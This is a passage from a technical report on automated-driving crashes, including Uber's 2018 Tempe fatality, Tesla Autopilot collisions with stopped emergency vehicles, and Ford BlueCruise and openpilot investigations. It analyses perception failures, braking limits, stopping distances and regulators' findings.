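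If a label lasted until the next update, the software could predict a path from the history it had gathered since the label changed and the goal it assigned to that label. For a vehicle or bicycle, the goal was generally to stay in its lane. So at 3.9 and 2.5 seconds before impact, the software predicted that Herzberg would travel along the left through lane, beside the car and never in front of it.

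The software assigned no goal to objects labelled "other" and treated them as stationary. This is reasonable for a traffic cone, but when the unidentified object is a person walking towards the car's lane, the rule discards the most important information, which is the person's movement.

Herzberg entered the left through lane about 3.9 seconds before impact and was partly in the car's lane 1.5 seconds before impact. The left through lane is 4.1 metres wide, so she was walking at roughly 1.7 metres per second, a brisk pace. Extending a straight line through her positions would have put her in the car's lane well before the car arrived.

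The lost history can't fully explain this failure, although it is the best-known part. From 2.6 seconds before impact, the label "bicycle" held for 1.1 seconds, during which Herzberg moved almost two metres closer to the car's lane. For most of that time the software had a history of her movement, yet it still predicted that she would ride along the left lane. NTSB does not say how the software weighed an object's goal against its past movement, but here the goal seems to have counted for more. Before that, the label "other" had held for a second, with a prediction of no movement, while she walked well over a metre. The two periods together make up nearly half of the 4.4 seconds between the software detecting her and recognising the emergency.

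NTSB writes that the software could identify pedestrians away from a crosswalk but assigned them no goal. It might still predict from their measured speed that they would cross, as long as it kept labelling them as pedestrians. If this description is right, a steady "pedestrian" label could have produced a correct path, because no goal would have made the software predict movement along the lane. IEEE Spectrum's *NTSB Investigation Into Deadly Uber Self-Driving Car Crash Reveals Lax Attitude* instead reported that the software could not classify an object as a pedestrian unless it was near a crosswalk. One sentence in NTSB's final report can be read that way, but the first description is more detailed and probably more reliable.

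Uber had reason to expect people to cross outside crosswalks. Its operator training used motorised dummies as pedestrians and taught trainees to look out for jaywalkers. Operators told investigators they routinely encountered jaywalkers, and the fleet had driven this route about 50,000 times.

Labels also changed in driving data from Lyft, another ride-hailing company, where *Heterogeneous-Agent Trajectory Forecasting Incorporating Class Uncertainty* (2021) counted 45 kinds of label switch. The paper proposed giving the prediction step the probability of every label instead of only the most likely label. If the classifier gives an object 45% for "vehicle", 40% for "other" and 15% for "pedestrian", passing on only "vehicle" leaves out the 55% probability that the object is something else. A small change in the lidar returns can also make "other" the most likely label. A system that handles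 each label differently then changes its prediction completely, though the probabilities have barely changed.

*The Impact of Class Uncertainty Propagation in Perception-Based Motion Planning* (Shah, Ivanovic and colleagues, 2026) compares this approach with a nearly identical predictor that ignores label probabilities. Each predictor produced five possible paths per road user, and the researchers measured how far the best one strayed from the real path over three seconds. The average error was 0.63 metres with the probabilities and 0.72 metres without them. Assuming each object kept its current velocity gave an error of 1.29 metres. The gain from the probabilities is modest, and it is an average over recorded traffic, so it does not show how either predictor would handle a person walking a bicycle across a road at night. Feeding probabilities into Uber's software would have helped only if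 some of the possible labels led it to predict a crossing path, and "vehicle", "bicycle" and "other" did not.

### One second without brakes

Uber's software detected the emergency 1.2 seconds before impact and then, by design, withheld braking for one second. It classified a situation as an emergency if avoiding a collision required deceleration above 7 m/s² or jerk (the rate at which deceleration builds up) above 5 m/s³. Uber called the one-second delay "action suppression" and intended it to guard against false alarms. During the delay, the software calculated another path and the operator had a chance to take over.

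The system did not alert the operator when the hold began. IEEE Spectrum reported that it did, but NTSB states that it did not. The alert came when the hold ended, 0.2 seconds before impact, with the car less than four metres from Herzberg.

After the hold, the software braked as hard as its limits allowed if that could still prevent the collision. Otherwise, it sounded the alert and slowed gradually. It was not designed to brake hard just to make an unavoidable impact less severe.

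These rules almost ruled out hard braking for a real obstacle that stayed in the lane. The one-second hold began only when braking within the limits could no longer prevent a collision, and at about 42 mph the car travelled another 19 metres during the hold. After that, the software could brake in time only if the obstacle had moved or the car had found another path. The design protected passengers from hard braking on false alarms, but it left the operator to handle most real obstacles that were detected late.

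The press reported part of this story within two months. Meyer (2018), in *Uber Reportedly Knows Why Its Self-Driving Tech Didn’t Prevent the Deadly Arizona*, relayed a report by The Information that the software had detected Herzberg but decided it "didn’t need to react right away". The Information attributed this to tuning that made the car react less to harmless objects such as a floating plastic bag. 4brad's blog post *Early leaks and reports on Uber weren't too long on the truth* compared the leaks with the final findings and rated them poorly. A reader replied that this leak seemed correct, since Uber had added a delay. The reader has a point about the delay, but nothing in the timeline suggests that the software dismissed Herzberg as a plastic bag. Until the last 1.5 seconds, it treated her as outside the car's path because of where it predicted she would go.

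The Volvo also had its own emergency braking system, City Safety, which could detect pedestrians and cyclists, warn the driver and brake. It worked when a person was driving but switched off whenever Uber's software took control. Uber and Volvo gave two reasons for this. The two systems' radars used the same frequencies and were likely to interfere with each other, and the brake module had no way to prioritize one system's command over the other's if both ordered it to brake.

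Volvo later simulated what City Safety would have done in 20 variations of Herzberg's speed and angle, based on the video. The system would have warned a driver 2.5 seconds before impact and started braking at 1.4 seconds. The car missed her in 17 variations, because slowing down gave her time to walk past, and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three. Volvo ran the simulation itself and assumed perfect sensors, so this is a best case. However, Thatcham Research, a British vehicle-testing organisation, recreated the scene on a closed course with a standard XC90 and a dummy pushing a bicycle, and the car either avoided the dummy or slowed considerably before hitting it.

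### When braking had to begin

The stopping formula d = v·t + v²/2a assumes that deceleration reaches its full value at once. Uber's software could raise it by only 5 m/s² each second, so it needed 1.4 seconds to reach 7 m/s². Leaving out reaction time, the stopping distance with maximum deceleration a and maximum jerk j is

d = v²/2a + va/2j − a³/24j²

The second term is the extra distance the car covers while the brakes build up, and the third is a small correction. At 45 mph, or 20.1 metres per second, the terms come to 28.9 + 14.1 − 0.6, or about 42 metres. The car would cover that distance in 2.1 seconds at its original speed, which is the alarm deadline if the software reacts instantly. A processing delay of 0.4 seconds makes the deadline 2.5 seconds.

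The result depends strongly on the braking limits. The table compares Uber's limits at the time with its later jerk limit and the car's maximum deceleration, which Tempe police measured at 0.92 g.

| Braking from 45 mph | Stopping distance | Latest start before impact |
|---|---|---|
| 7 m/s², jerk limit 5 m/s³ | 42 m | 2.1 s |
| 7 m/s², jerk limit 20 m/s³ | 32 m | 1.6 s |
| Full braking at once | 22 m | 1.1 s |

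Most of the label changes came before the 2.1-second deadline. The label changed from "vehicle" to "other" 5.2 seconds before impact and back to "vehicle" at 4.2 seconds. It then switched between the two several times from 3.8 to 2.7 seconds, and became "bicycle" at 2.6 seconds. With the processing delay, that change came only a tenth of a second before the deadline. The last two changes, to "other" at 1.5 seconds and back to "bicycle" at 1.2 seconds, came too late.

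An alarm set to go off at the third change of label would have sounded about 3.8 seconds before impact, with time left before the deadline. An alarm that went off only if the label was changing at the deadline would not have sounded, because the label stayed "bicycle" from 2.6 to 1.5 seconds before impact, so a monitor would have needed a record of the earlier changes.

The software recognised the emergency 1.2 seconds before impact, 0.9 seconds too late to stop within its own limits. IEEE Spectrum wrote that the car could still have slammed on its brakes to reduce the impact, but the software's limits did not allow such sudden braking. Based on the recorded speeds, the car was about 22 metres from Herzberg. If it had started braking then, under its jerk limit of 5 m/s³, it would have hit her at about 35 mph instead of 39. With the jerk limit that Uber adopted later, the impact speed would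 have been about 23 mph. The slow build-up of braking therefore made more difference than the one-second hold, which mattered less than its reputation suggests.

A human driver can brake harder than Uber's software could, but takes longer to react. With a reaction time of 1.5 seconds and full braking, an attentive operator would have needed an alert about 2.6 seconds before impact to stop in time. NTSB estimated that an attentive operator would have had between two and four seconds to notice Herzberg and respond. NTSB counted either from when the software detected her or from 3.9 seconds before impact, when the car left a curve and she would have come into a driver's normal field of view. The estimate is cautious, because it appears to subtract the full 2.1 seconds that an emergency stop takes. A braking car covers half as much ground in that time as it would at constant speed, so the operator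 had about a second more.

### Was the system confident?

Uber's software reported no sensor or system failure during the trip. It didn't slow down for Herzberg, and it gave the operator no warning about her until the alert 0.2 seconds before impact. Each time it changed her label, it acted on the new one and disregarded the old one. The crash therefore counts as a case of confident misperception.

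The label "other" complicates this because it meant that the software had detected something it could not identify. Herzberg had this label for at least 1.3 seconds, plus part of the period of rapid switching. But the next step treated the unidentified object as stationary, which is a very definite prediction, so the predicted path that the car acted on did not reflect the uncertainty in the perception output. Tempe fits the definition better as a misprediction of her path than as a misclassification.

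*Robust Deep Learning for Autonomous Driving* (2022) argues that a system that assigned high uncertainty to its wrong predictions could have avoided both the Tempe and Williston crashes by raising an alarm or returning control to the driver. At Tempe, this depends on the classifier's scores, which have not been published and can't be inferred from the timeline. If "vehicle" and "other" were nearly tied, at 0.48 and 0.46, say, a monitor would have repeatedly detected a low winning score, starting more than a second before the deadline. If the classifier gave "vehicle" 0.95 in one frame and "other" 0.95 in the next, a monitor reading each score on its own would have detected no problem.

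Still, the argument is stronger for Tempe than for Williston, since at Tempe there was an object to be uncertain about. A check of the label history would also have worked in either case, because it needs no scores. *Formalizing and Evaluating Requirements of Perception Systems for Automated Vehicles* (2022), which cites the Tempe crash, gives an example of such a rule, requiring an object to have the correct label in at least four of every five frames. On the road, the software has no correct labels to compare against, so a live version could require only that the label stay the same. Herzberg's incorrect "bicycle" label would have passed that test for a full second.

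An alarm also needs to trigger a useful response. Handing control to the operator would have been a poor fallback at Tempe, because she was not watching the road. *Fast or Accurate?* (2022) suggests a better one, arguing that because there were no other cars on the road, the car could probably have slowed down safely while it identified what it had detected. The article attributes the problem to conflicting information from the sensors, which matches only the start of the timeline. From 5.2 seconds before impact, every label came from the lidar, so the conflict was mostly between successive lidar readings. The argument for slowing down applies to either kind of conflict.

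The rapid switching started 3.8 seconds before impact, when the car was about 72 metres away. If the car had begun to brake gently then, at 2 m/s², a rough calculation suggests it would have reached the crossing point nearly a second later than it did, at about 24 mph. Herzberg would have walked another metre and a half in that time, which might have taken her clear of the car. Otherwise, the car would have hit her at a much lower speed. Braking for a false alarm would have delayed the passengers by a few seconds and tugged them slightly forward, though a car that braked for every unstable label might do so very often.

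### Uber's changes and its rerun of the crash

Uber stopped testing on public roads the day after the crash and resumed nine months later, on a one-mile loop in Pittsburgh at no more than 25 mph. By then it had changed most of the rules described above. The software now kept an object's tracking history when the label changed, and it could predict that a pedestrian would cross away from a crosswalk. Uber had removed action suppression in stages, allowed hard braking to soften an unavoidable impact and raised the jerk limit from 5 to 20 m/s³. It had also resolved both of the stated reasons for switching off City Safety, by moving its own radars to a different frequency and working with Volvo to set priorities between the two systems' brake commands, so City Safety could stay on.

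At NTSB's request, Uber ran the sensor data from the crash through a September 2018 version of the software to see what difference these changes would have made. According to NTSB's factual report, Uber said the new version correctly labelled Herzberg as a pedestrian about 88 metres away, 4.5 seconds before the original impact. It predicted that she would cross into the car's path and started controlled braking more than four seconds before impact. A car at that distance could stop with a deceleration of less than 3 m/s², which is much gentler than emergency braking.

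Uber ran this test itself, on software it had revised after the crash, and the published account doesn't say whether the developers had used the crash recording to tune it. The new version also included other changes, so the result can't show how much the retained tracking history contributed. But the sensor data was the same as in the crash, so it must have contained enough information to identify a pedestrian in time, and the original failure lay in the software that interpreted it.

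The rerun covered a single scene, so it doesn't show how often the new software would have braked for no reason. Uber told NTSB that hard braking for false hazards had not increased since it removed action suppression. This is only partly reassuring, because a car at 25 mph has more time to check a hazard than one at 45 mph, and a one-mile loop contains few surprises.

### Probable cause

The NTSB found that the probable cause of the crash was the operator's failure to monitor the road and the driving system because her phone distracted her throughout the trip. Records showed that her account was streaming a television show the whole time. She looked down towards the bottom of the centre console for 34% of the time the car was moving, and 23 times in the last three minutes. On an earlier pass along the same stretch of road, she looked down for 26.5 seconds without a break.

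The NTSB listed Uber's inadequate risk assessment, its ineffective oversight of operators and its failure to address their complacency as contributing factors, and traced all of them to a poor safety culture. It also cited Arizona's weak oversight of testing and Herzberg's decision to cross outside a crosswalk while impaired by drugs. Uber had replaced its two-person crews with single operators about five months before the crash. Every car had a camera facing the operator, but supervisors rarely watched the recordings, and investigators found no evidence that anyone had checked those of the operator in the crash. NTSB's *Operations Factors Group Chairman’s Factual Report* adds that Uber's self-driving division had a technical system safety team but no separate operational safety division, no safety manager and no formal safety plan.

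The NTSB did not include the misperception in the probable cause. It expected a system under development to make such mistakes, and criticised Uber for removing the protections that should have caught them. This is a sound way to judge a test programme, but it gives less guidance on a car with no operator, where the software's response to its own unstable output may be the last protection.

In 2019 prosecutors said that Uber was not criminally liable, and the company settled with Herzberg's family out of court (Ryan et al., *What's my role?*, 2024). The operator, charged with negligent homicide, pleaded guilty to endangerment in July 2023 and received three years of supervised probation (Newsday, *The backup driver in the 1st death by a fully autonomous car*, 2023).

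## Culver City 2018 and later crashes into stopped emergency vehicles

On the morning of 22 January 2018, eight weeks before the Tempe crash, a Tesla Model S on Autopilot drove into the back of a fire truck on Interstate 405 in Culver City, California. The truck was parked diagonally across the carpool lane with its emergency lights on because of an earlier collision on the other side of the highway. It was empty, and the crash injured nobody. Tesla considered divided highways such as I-405 suitable for Autopilot, so the road-type check that would have blocked Autopilot in the two Florida crashes would have allowed it here.

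### The last 15 seconds

The Tesla was following other vehicles in slow traffic. NTSB's *Rear-End Collision Between a Car Operating with Advanced Driver Assistance Systems* gives its speed and following distance, based on data Tesla downloaded from the car.

| Time before impact | Tesla's speed | Lane ahead, according to the car |
|---|---|---|
| 15 to 8 s | Rises from 9 to 18 mph | Lead vehicle 9 to 14 m ahead |
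| 7 to 4 s | Steady at 21 mph | A different lead vehicle, with the gap shrinking from 45 to 33 m |
| 4 to 3 s | 21 mph | Lead vehicle moves out to the right |
| 3 to 0.5 s | Rising | No lead vehicle |
| 0.49 s | Still rising | Stationary object detected, collision warning sounds |
| 0 s | 31 mph | Impact, without automatic emergency braking |

The car was less than seven metres from the fire truck when the warning sounded. As in the Florida crashes, AEB needed the camera and radar to agree. Tesla told NTSB that complex or unusual vehicle shapes can delay or prevent classification. A fire truck parked at an angle is an unusual shape, but nobody can confirm that it affected classification in this crash because the camera data were not available.

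The driver had coffee and a bagel with him. He told investigators that he noticed the vehicle ahead change lanes but never saw the truck. The car had detected no hands on the wheel for 3 minutes and 41 seconds. No reminder was due because the software waited ten minutes before giving one at speeds between 8 and 25 mph. Tesla later cut the wait to two minutes.

### Why cruise control sped up

The driver had set the cruise speed to 80 mph, and the Tesla was driving below that speed only because it was following a slower vehicle. When that vehicle left the lane, the software began to accelerate from 21 mph towards 80.

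As at Williston, cruise control treated a lane with no detected vehicle as empty. It also had no separate mode for road that had just come into view. A large SUV or pickup had been blocking the view of the fire truck until a moment before. Engineers call this a cut-out, and it is hard for any driver assistance system to handle. Euro NCAP, the European car-safety rating programme, included cut-outs in a preliminary evaluation of cruise control in 2018. According to NTSB, several models performed inadequately in tests with stationary vehicles.

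The log contained a hint that the lane was not clear. The gap to the lead vehicle shrank by 12 metres in three seconds while the Tesla held 21 mph, so the lead vehicle was averaging about 12 mph. A vehicle that slows and then leaves its lane may be avoiding something. NTSB's *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026), which covers two later crashes, identifies a sudden lane change ahead as a cue for human drivers. In Culver City, the Tesla's cruise control responded to the lead vehicle's lane change by speeding up.

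If the Tesla's speed rose steadily over the last three seconds, it was about 35 metres from the truck when it began to accelerate, which left ample room for either the automated system or the driver to stop it. From 21 mph, a car braking at 7 m/s² stops in 6.3 metres. The total stopping distance is about 10 metres with a 0.4-second processing delay and about 20 metres with a human reaction time of 1.5 seconds.

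If the Tesla had held 21 mph instead of accelerating, it would have taken 3.7 seconds to reach the truck. Automatic braking could still have stopped it if the alarm had come within the first 2.6 seconds, and an attentive driver could have stopped it if the alarm had come within the first 1.5 seconds. In the actual crash, the deadline for automatic braking was about 1.3 seconds before impact, but the software detected the truck only about 0.5 seconds before impact.

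If the Tesla had held its speed but not detected the truck, it would still have hit it, at 21 mph instead of 31 and with less than half the energy. At 21 mph, though, even a detection as late as the real one might have been enough to prevent the crash. In its 2026 report, NTSB calculates emergency stops with a deceleration of 1 g (9.8 m/s²) after a delay of 0.2 seconds. On those assumptions, a car at 21 mph stops in 6.4 metres, and the Tesla detected the truck from about 6.6 metres away. That margin is too small to be sure the car would have stopped in time, but at its actual speed it could not have.

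A rule to hold speed briefly after a cut-out would also delay drivers very little. If a car waits three seconds before accelerating from 21 to 31 mph, it ends up about 13 metres behind where it would have been, a delay of one second. Some drivers would find this irritating in heavy traffic, but it is far milder than braking for nothing. The rule would also work without a confidence score, because it would depend only on whether the lead vehicle had just left the lane.

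### Why stopped vehicles are hard to pick out

A stopped vehicle, like the crossing trailers in Florida, has the same closing speed on radar as a sign or a bridge, so the software must tell them apart by position, shape or echo strength.

An object's position is less useful for determining whether it is in the car's path when the object is farther away. If a radar is half a metre above the road and a bridge is five metres above it, the bridge is 8.5 degrees above the radar's horizontal from 30 metres away, but only 2.6 degrees above it from 100 metres. At that distance, a radar that measures vertical angles coarsely may not be able to distinguish an echo from the road from one above it. Similarly, a sign four metres to the side of the car's path is only 2.3 degrees off-centre at 100 metres, and on a bend it may be straight ahead. A car at 75 mph needs 80 metres for braking alone, so objects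 have to be classified at about the distance where these angles become small.

Stopped vehicles are also rare compared with the fixed objects that resemble them, so designers filter out stationary echoes to limit false braking. As an illustration, suppose a car passes ten signs, bridges and barriers per mile and meets one stopped vehicle in its lane every 10,000 miles. If the software mistakes one fixed object in 10,000 for an obstacle, the car will brake unnecessarily ten times for every stopped vehicle it meets.

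The filter does not necessarily apply to a vehicle that stops while the sensors are tracking it. Ford, whose cars feature in the 2026 NTSB report, counts a vehicle as stationary only if the sensors have never classified it as moving. A system designed this way can repeatedly follow traffic to a standstill and still fail to respond to a fire truck that parked before the car arrived. Drivers who have only experienced the system stopping behind traffic could easily come to expect too much of it.

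A camera can help because fire trucks and bridges look different, but the software must recognise the truck, often from an odd angle.

The car behaves the same way whether the software fails to detect a stopped vehicle or detects it and ignores it under a rule, but the remedies differ. Better training images or sensors can reduce missed detections, but they do not help if a later rule discards the object. A monitor that checks for low confidence scores would not help either, because the software could detect the fire truck with a confidence of 0.95 and then ignore it for being stationary.

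The Culver City data do not establish which of these happened. They show a detection 0.49 seconds before impact, but not whether the radar had been receiving an echo from the truck before then. The owner's manual warned that cruise control might not brake for stationary vehicles, "especially" above 50 mph and after the vehicle ahead had moved out of the lane. The speed at Culver City never exceeded 31 mph, so speed alone is a poor explanation.

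The NTSB attributed the crash to the driver's inattention and overreliance on Autopilot, his use of it against Tesla's guidance, and Autopilot's design, which let him disengage from driving.

### Sixteen crashes at roadside scenes

By the summer of 2021, NHTSA knew of eleven crashes in which Teslas had hit vehicles at emergency scenes. The agency opened an investigation, PE21-020, in August and upgraded it to an engineering analysis, EA22-002, the following June. By then the agency had removed one crash from its list, because the parked vehicle was out of traffic with no lights on, and added six others. The resulting sixteen crashes include the one in Culver City and one into a police car in Montgomery County, Texas. Some of the struck vehicles were road maintenance trucks.

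NHTSA's *Autopilot & First Responder Scenes* (2022) found that forward collision warning activated immediately before impact in most of the sixteen crashes, and that automatic emergency braking intervened in about half. So in many of these crashes the car did detect the vehicle ahead, but detected it or acted on it too late.

On average, Autopilot gave up control less than one second before the first impact, too late for even an attentive driver to take over. In the crashes with video, the driver could have seen the scene for an average of eight seconds before impact. All the crashes happened on controlled-access highways, the kind of road Tesla recommended for Autopilot.

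The drivers were mostly doing what the car's monitoring required. In all eleven crashes with detailed data, the car recorded hands on the wheel before impact, but no driver took evasive action between five and two seconds before the crash. Nine of the drivers had received no reminder until the last minute before impact, and four of those had received none at all during that use of Autopilot.

That eight-second average needs some care, as at Williston, because some of the times were shorter and a driver who sees flashing lights may not be able to tell at once which lane the vehicle is in. But an alarm five seconds after the scene appeared would still have left three seconds, enough for automatic braking to stop a car travelling at up to about 80 mph.

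### What 956 crash reports can show

The investigation grew well beyond emergency scenes. By August 2023, NHTSA had reviewed 956 crashes in which Autopilot was allegedly in use. It excluded 489 for reasons such as too little information, another driver's fault or no sign that Autopilot was on. The other 467 fell into three groups.

| Type of crash | Crashes |
|---|---|
| Front of the Tesla hit a vehicle, person or object in its path | 211 |
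| Tesla lost grip on a slippery road | 145 |
| Driver switched off automatic steering, apparently by accident, and the car left its lane | 111 |

Thirteen of the 211 frontal crashes were fatal, killing 14 people. For 109 frontal crashes, NHTSA could measure how long an attentive driver would have been able to see the hazard.

The hazard was visible for at least five seconds in 59 of the 109 crashes, including 19 in which it was visible for ten seconds or more. Even at 75 mph, five seconds is longer than the alarm deadline for either automatic braking or a driver. In another 42 crashes the hazard was visible for between two and five seconds, so the outcome would have depended on speed and on how quickly the software or driver responded. Only eight crashes left less than two seconds. In most of the 109 crashes, then, the camera probably had the hazard in view early enough for a better perception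 system to change the outcome.

In 135 crashes with data on the driver's response, 82% of drivers either did not brake or braked less than a second before impact.

These figures cannot show how often Autopilot fails to respond to a stopped vehicle, because they cover only crashes, and nobody counted the emergency scenes at which it slowed down or the driver took over. They also cannot be turned into a crash rate per mile, because Tesla does not learn of every crash. It relies mainly on its cars' data connection, which may fail in a crash, and it largely receives data only when airbags or similar devices deploy. NHTSA found that airbags deploy in 18% of police-reported crashes. If Autopilot crashes follow the same pattern, Tesla could be missing about four out of five.

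Comparisons with other manufacturers have the opposite problem. Most of them have no such connection and wait for customers to report a crash, so Tesla's count may look worse partly because Tesla hears about more crashes. NHTSA therefore also examined how avoidable each crash was, rather than basing its conclusions on a simple comparison of rates.

The review provides even less evidence about confident misperception. A frontal crash could follow from a missed detection, a discarded detection or poor path planning, and NHTSA's categories do not distinguish among these causes. The 211 crashes provide extensive evidence that the car and driver both failed to respond, but not of how many crashes involved a missed detection.

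### A recall aimed at the driver

Tesla filed recall 23V838 on 12 December 2023, covering just over two million cars. NHTSA's *Autopilot System Driver Controls* (2024) summarises the filing, in which Tesla accepted that Autopilot's controls might not be enough to prevent drivers from misusing it. Tesla's remedy was to make the warnings more effective and to reduce mode confusion, which is when a driver is mistaken about which features are on. The summary describes no change to how the car detects stopped vehicles.

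This makes sense for a Level 2 system, because a more attentive driver would help with fire trucks, crossing trailers and hazards nobody has anticipated, whereas better detection would help only with the kinds of object engineers had worked on. NHTSA's timing data also suggest that an attentive driver could have avoided many of the crashes.

More frequent reminders make the driver more likely to be watching at the right moment, but the car still gives no sign when its perception is wrong. The timing of the reminders doesn't depend on what is ahead, so the car may give none as it approaches a stopped fire truck.

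NHTSA closed EA22-002 on 25 April 2024 and opened a recall query, RQ24009, to assess whether the remedy worked. According to Weatherbed's *Tesla's Autopilot is under investigation again following 'recall' software update*, crashes in cars that had already received the update prompted the query. The query concerns the same remedy, so its main subject is again whether drivers pay attention, not what the cameras detect.

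### Ford's rule for stationary vehicles

Two fatal crashes in early 2024 involved Ford's BlueCruise, a Level 2 system that lets drivers take their hands off the wheel on approved highways while a camera checks that they are looking at the road. In San Antonio, Texas, on the night of 24 February, a Ford Mustang Mach-E hit a Honda that had stopped in the centre lane of Interstate 10, killing the Honda's driver. Eight days later in Philadelphia, another Mach-E hit two cars that had stopped in the left lane of Interstate 95 and killed their drivers. None of the stopped cars were emergency vehicles, but the software had the same task of detecting and responding to a stopped vehicle in its lane.

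According to NTSB, the cruise control in these cars was designed not to slow down for a detected stationary vehicle when the car was travelling above 65 mph. NHTSA's *Collisions Involving Ford BlueCruise* (2025) puts the threshold at 62 mph (100 km/h). Neither document explains the difference, but it does not affect these crashes because both cars were travelling at more than 70 mph. Ford said the limit was meant to avoid false alarms, because the software was more likely to select the wrong target at long range, and sudden braking without cause could endanger surrounding traffic.

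The owner's manual said that cruise control was not a collision avoidance system, but it did not mention the speed above which cruise control ignored every stationary vehicle ahead. Drivers could still take their hands off the wheel above that speed, up to 80 mph.

AEB was a separate system that could act on stationary vehicles at speeds up to the car's maximum, but it required high confidence from the combined radar and camera data. Ford told NTSB that it would not expect AEB of that generation to reach that confidence for a stationary vehicle at highway speed in the dark. In those conditions, the driver could not rely on either of the car's automatic systems to brake.

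| | Culver City | San Antonio | Philadelphia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed at impact | 31 mph | 75 mph | 72 mph |
| Time with a clear view | 3 to 4 s | About 12 s | At most 5 s |
| Deadline, automatic braking | About 1.3 s | 2.8 s | 2.7 s |
| First recorded detection of the stopped vehicle | 0.49 s | Not recorded | 0.4 s |
| Collision warning | 0.49 s | None | Requested 0.2 s before impact |
| AEB | None | None | None |

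The San Antonio scene was easier for a sensor. The road was straight and lit, the weather was clear, and at least some of the Honda's rear lights were probably on. Another driver had swerved around the Honda at least five seconds ahead of the Ford, so this was not a cut-out. Detecting the Honda at any point in the first nine seconds would have been early enough for automatic braking. But the published data don't show whether the software ever detected it, and under Ford's rule, cruise control would have maintained its speed even if it had.

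The Philadelphia car's BlueCruise module recorded more, including the position of the vehicle it was treating as the lead vehicle during the last two seconds before impact. Two seconds before impact, this was a moving car about 71 metres ahead in the next lane, which had probably just swerved around the stopped cars. The nearer stopped car, a Hyundai Elantra, was about 64 metres ahead. Since the software was tracking a moving car farther away, distance alone cannot explain why it had not selected the Elantra.

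The module saves data only for the lead vehicle, so its record can't fully rule out that the software was tracking the Elantra as one of many other objects without treating it as relevant. NTSB concludes that the Elantra was "not yet detected" at that point.

The system first recorded the Elantra 0.4 seconds before impact, when it was 15 metres away. The camera detected no threat, so the NTSB thinks the detection most likely came from the radar. The combined system assigned low confidence to the Elantra being a threat, so it did not request automatic emergency braking. The collision warning has a lower threshold, and the software requested one about 0.2 seconds before impact, but nobody knows whether it sounded.

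This is a rare case in which investigators could see that the system's confidence was low. Low confidence made the car less cautious, because AEB brakes only when confidence is high. A confidence monitor, as usually proposed, would instead slow the car when confidence in a possible obstacle is low. It would not have helped with the low confidence recorded in Philadelphia, which came 0.4 seconds before impact, more than two seconds too late. To help, the monitor would have needed a low-confidence reading while the Elantra was still about 90 metres away, and the record does not go back that far.

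Slowing down for every doubtful object would also bring back the false alarms that Ford's threshold was meant to prevent. Whether the threshold was worthwhile depends on how often these cars would have braked for bridges and signs without it, which only Ford's testing could show. As at Williston, there were milder options than braking. For example, Ford could have required drivers to keep their hands on the wheel at speeds where cruise control ignored stationary vehicles.

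Both drivers had stopped paying attention to the road. In San Antonio, the driver looked ahead for about one of the last five seconds before the crash and mostly at the navigation screen for the rest. The car had warned him twice in the last half minute. The Philadelphia driver was drunk, driving 27 mph over the limit in a work zone, and probably using a phone held in front of the windscreen. The camera recorded her as looking at the road for all of the last five seconds.

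The NTSB gave the drivers' failure to respond as the probable cause of both crashes. For San Antonio, it also listed as a contributing factor that the car's automation, including AEB, could not detect and respond to the stationary vehicle. For Culver City, it cited the way Autopilot let the driver disengage, but not the system's failure to detect the truck in time.

Tests at the time did not cover these conditions. The US government's rating programme tested AEB against a stopped car at up to 25 mph, and Euro NCAP at up to 50 mph. The Mach-E did well in both. A new federal standard, which applies to most new cars from September 2029, requires AEB to avoid hitting a stopped vehicle at up to 62 mph, in daylight and at night, and to activate at up to 90 mph. NTSB estimates that a car travelling at 74 mph that began braking at the distance needed to stop from 62 mph would hit a stopped vehicle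 at about 39 mph. Slowing to that speed would reduce the risk of serious or fatal injury from about 76% to less than 1%.

NHTSA upgraded its own BlueCruise investigation in January 2025. It had collected reports of 32 crashes and 2,004 reports that involved no crash, from BlueCruise cars and other Fords with a similar hands-on system. Besides the two fatal crashes, it found four in which a Ford hit a stopped or slow vehicle or another stationary object in its lane. Many of the other reports described cruise control failing to slow for a stopped or slow vehicle, so that the driver or automatic emergency braking had to brake hard. These reports suggest that there were many near misses besides the fatal crashes, but they are complaints, and there is no count of uneventful stops to compare them with. Ford answered further questions from the agency in August 2025 and later amended some of its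 answers.

### Openpilot and stopped vehicles in 2026

The newest investigation concerns comma.ai, which sells devices that owners install themselves to add automated steering and speed control to many ordinary cars. The devices use the company's open-source software, openpilot. *NHTSA investigates comma.ai's openpilot over 5 crashes that killed 3* (Lambert, 2026), published by Electrek, reported that NHTSA opened the investigation on 21 September and that it covers about 30,000 devices. In all five crashes, a car with a comma device hit a stopped or slow vehicle in its own lane. Two of the crashes killed a total of three people, and four injured a total of eleven others.

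NHTSA's early review suggests that openpilot "may not have adequately detected or responded to" the vehicles ahead. That wording leaves open whether the software missed them or detected them but didn't brake enough. The agency has confirmed that the system was on in several of the five crashes.

In one of the fatal crashes, in February 2026, a 2022 Toyota RAV4 hit an emergency vehicle stopped on a highway in Ascension Parish, Louisiana. IT之家's *第三方后装智驾闯大祸* (2026), a Chinese account of reporting by TechCrunch, matches it to a crash described by state police. The emergency vehicle was an empty, fully marked police car in the left lane with its lights on. Two passengers in the back of the Toyota died. The Toyota was running FrogPilot, a version of openpilot modified by third parties, so Comma.ai's original code may not be to blame, and an investigation of the company may not reach whoever modified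 the code.

According to IT之家, Comma.ai had disclosed the weakness on its website, which warned that stationary vehicles in the lane can affect cruise control and that openpilot deliberately limits how hard it brakes. Limited braking makes the ride smoother and false alarms less dangerous, but it also makes the alarm deadline earlier. If a system travelling at 65 mph can brake at only 3.5 m/s², half the rate used in the calculations above, the alarm must come 4.6 seconds before impact instead of 2.5. The software would then have to recognise a stopped police car from about 130 metres away, where it is hardest to tell from a roadside sign.

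Driverless cars can have trouble with stationary objects too. As part of a 2026 investigation of crashes involving Avride's cars in Dallas and Austin, NHTSA is examining how the cars respond to stationary objects that partly block the lane.

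## Montgomery County and Fontana 2021: what recovered car data show

NHTSA published averages for the sixteen emergency-scene crashes it investigated, but little about what any single car had detected. For one of them, journalists obtained the car's video and part of its logs. Early on 27 February 2021, a 2019 Tesla Model X travelling at 54 mph on Autopilot hit police vehicles parked on a highway in Montgomery County, Texas, during a traffic stop. The crash injured five officers and sent the person they had pulled over to hospital.

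The material appeared in The Wall Street Journal's 2023 video *Exclusive Tesla Footage Suggests Reasons for Autopilot Crashes*. The language-learning site VoiceTube has a transcript.

### The Texas logs

The driver, who police said was drunk, set out just before 12:30 a.m. and switched on Autopilot at 64 mph about four minutes later. During the 45-minute trip, the car issued 150 reminders to hold the wheel, about one every 16 seconds. The driver complied with all of them, which met the Tesla monitoring system's standard for driver attention.

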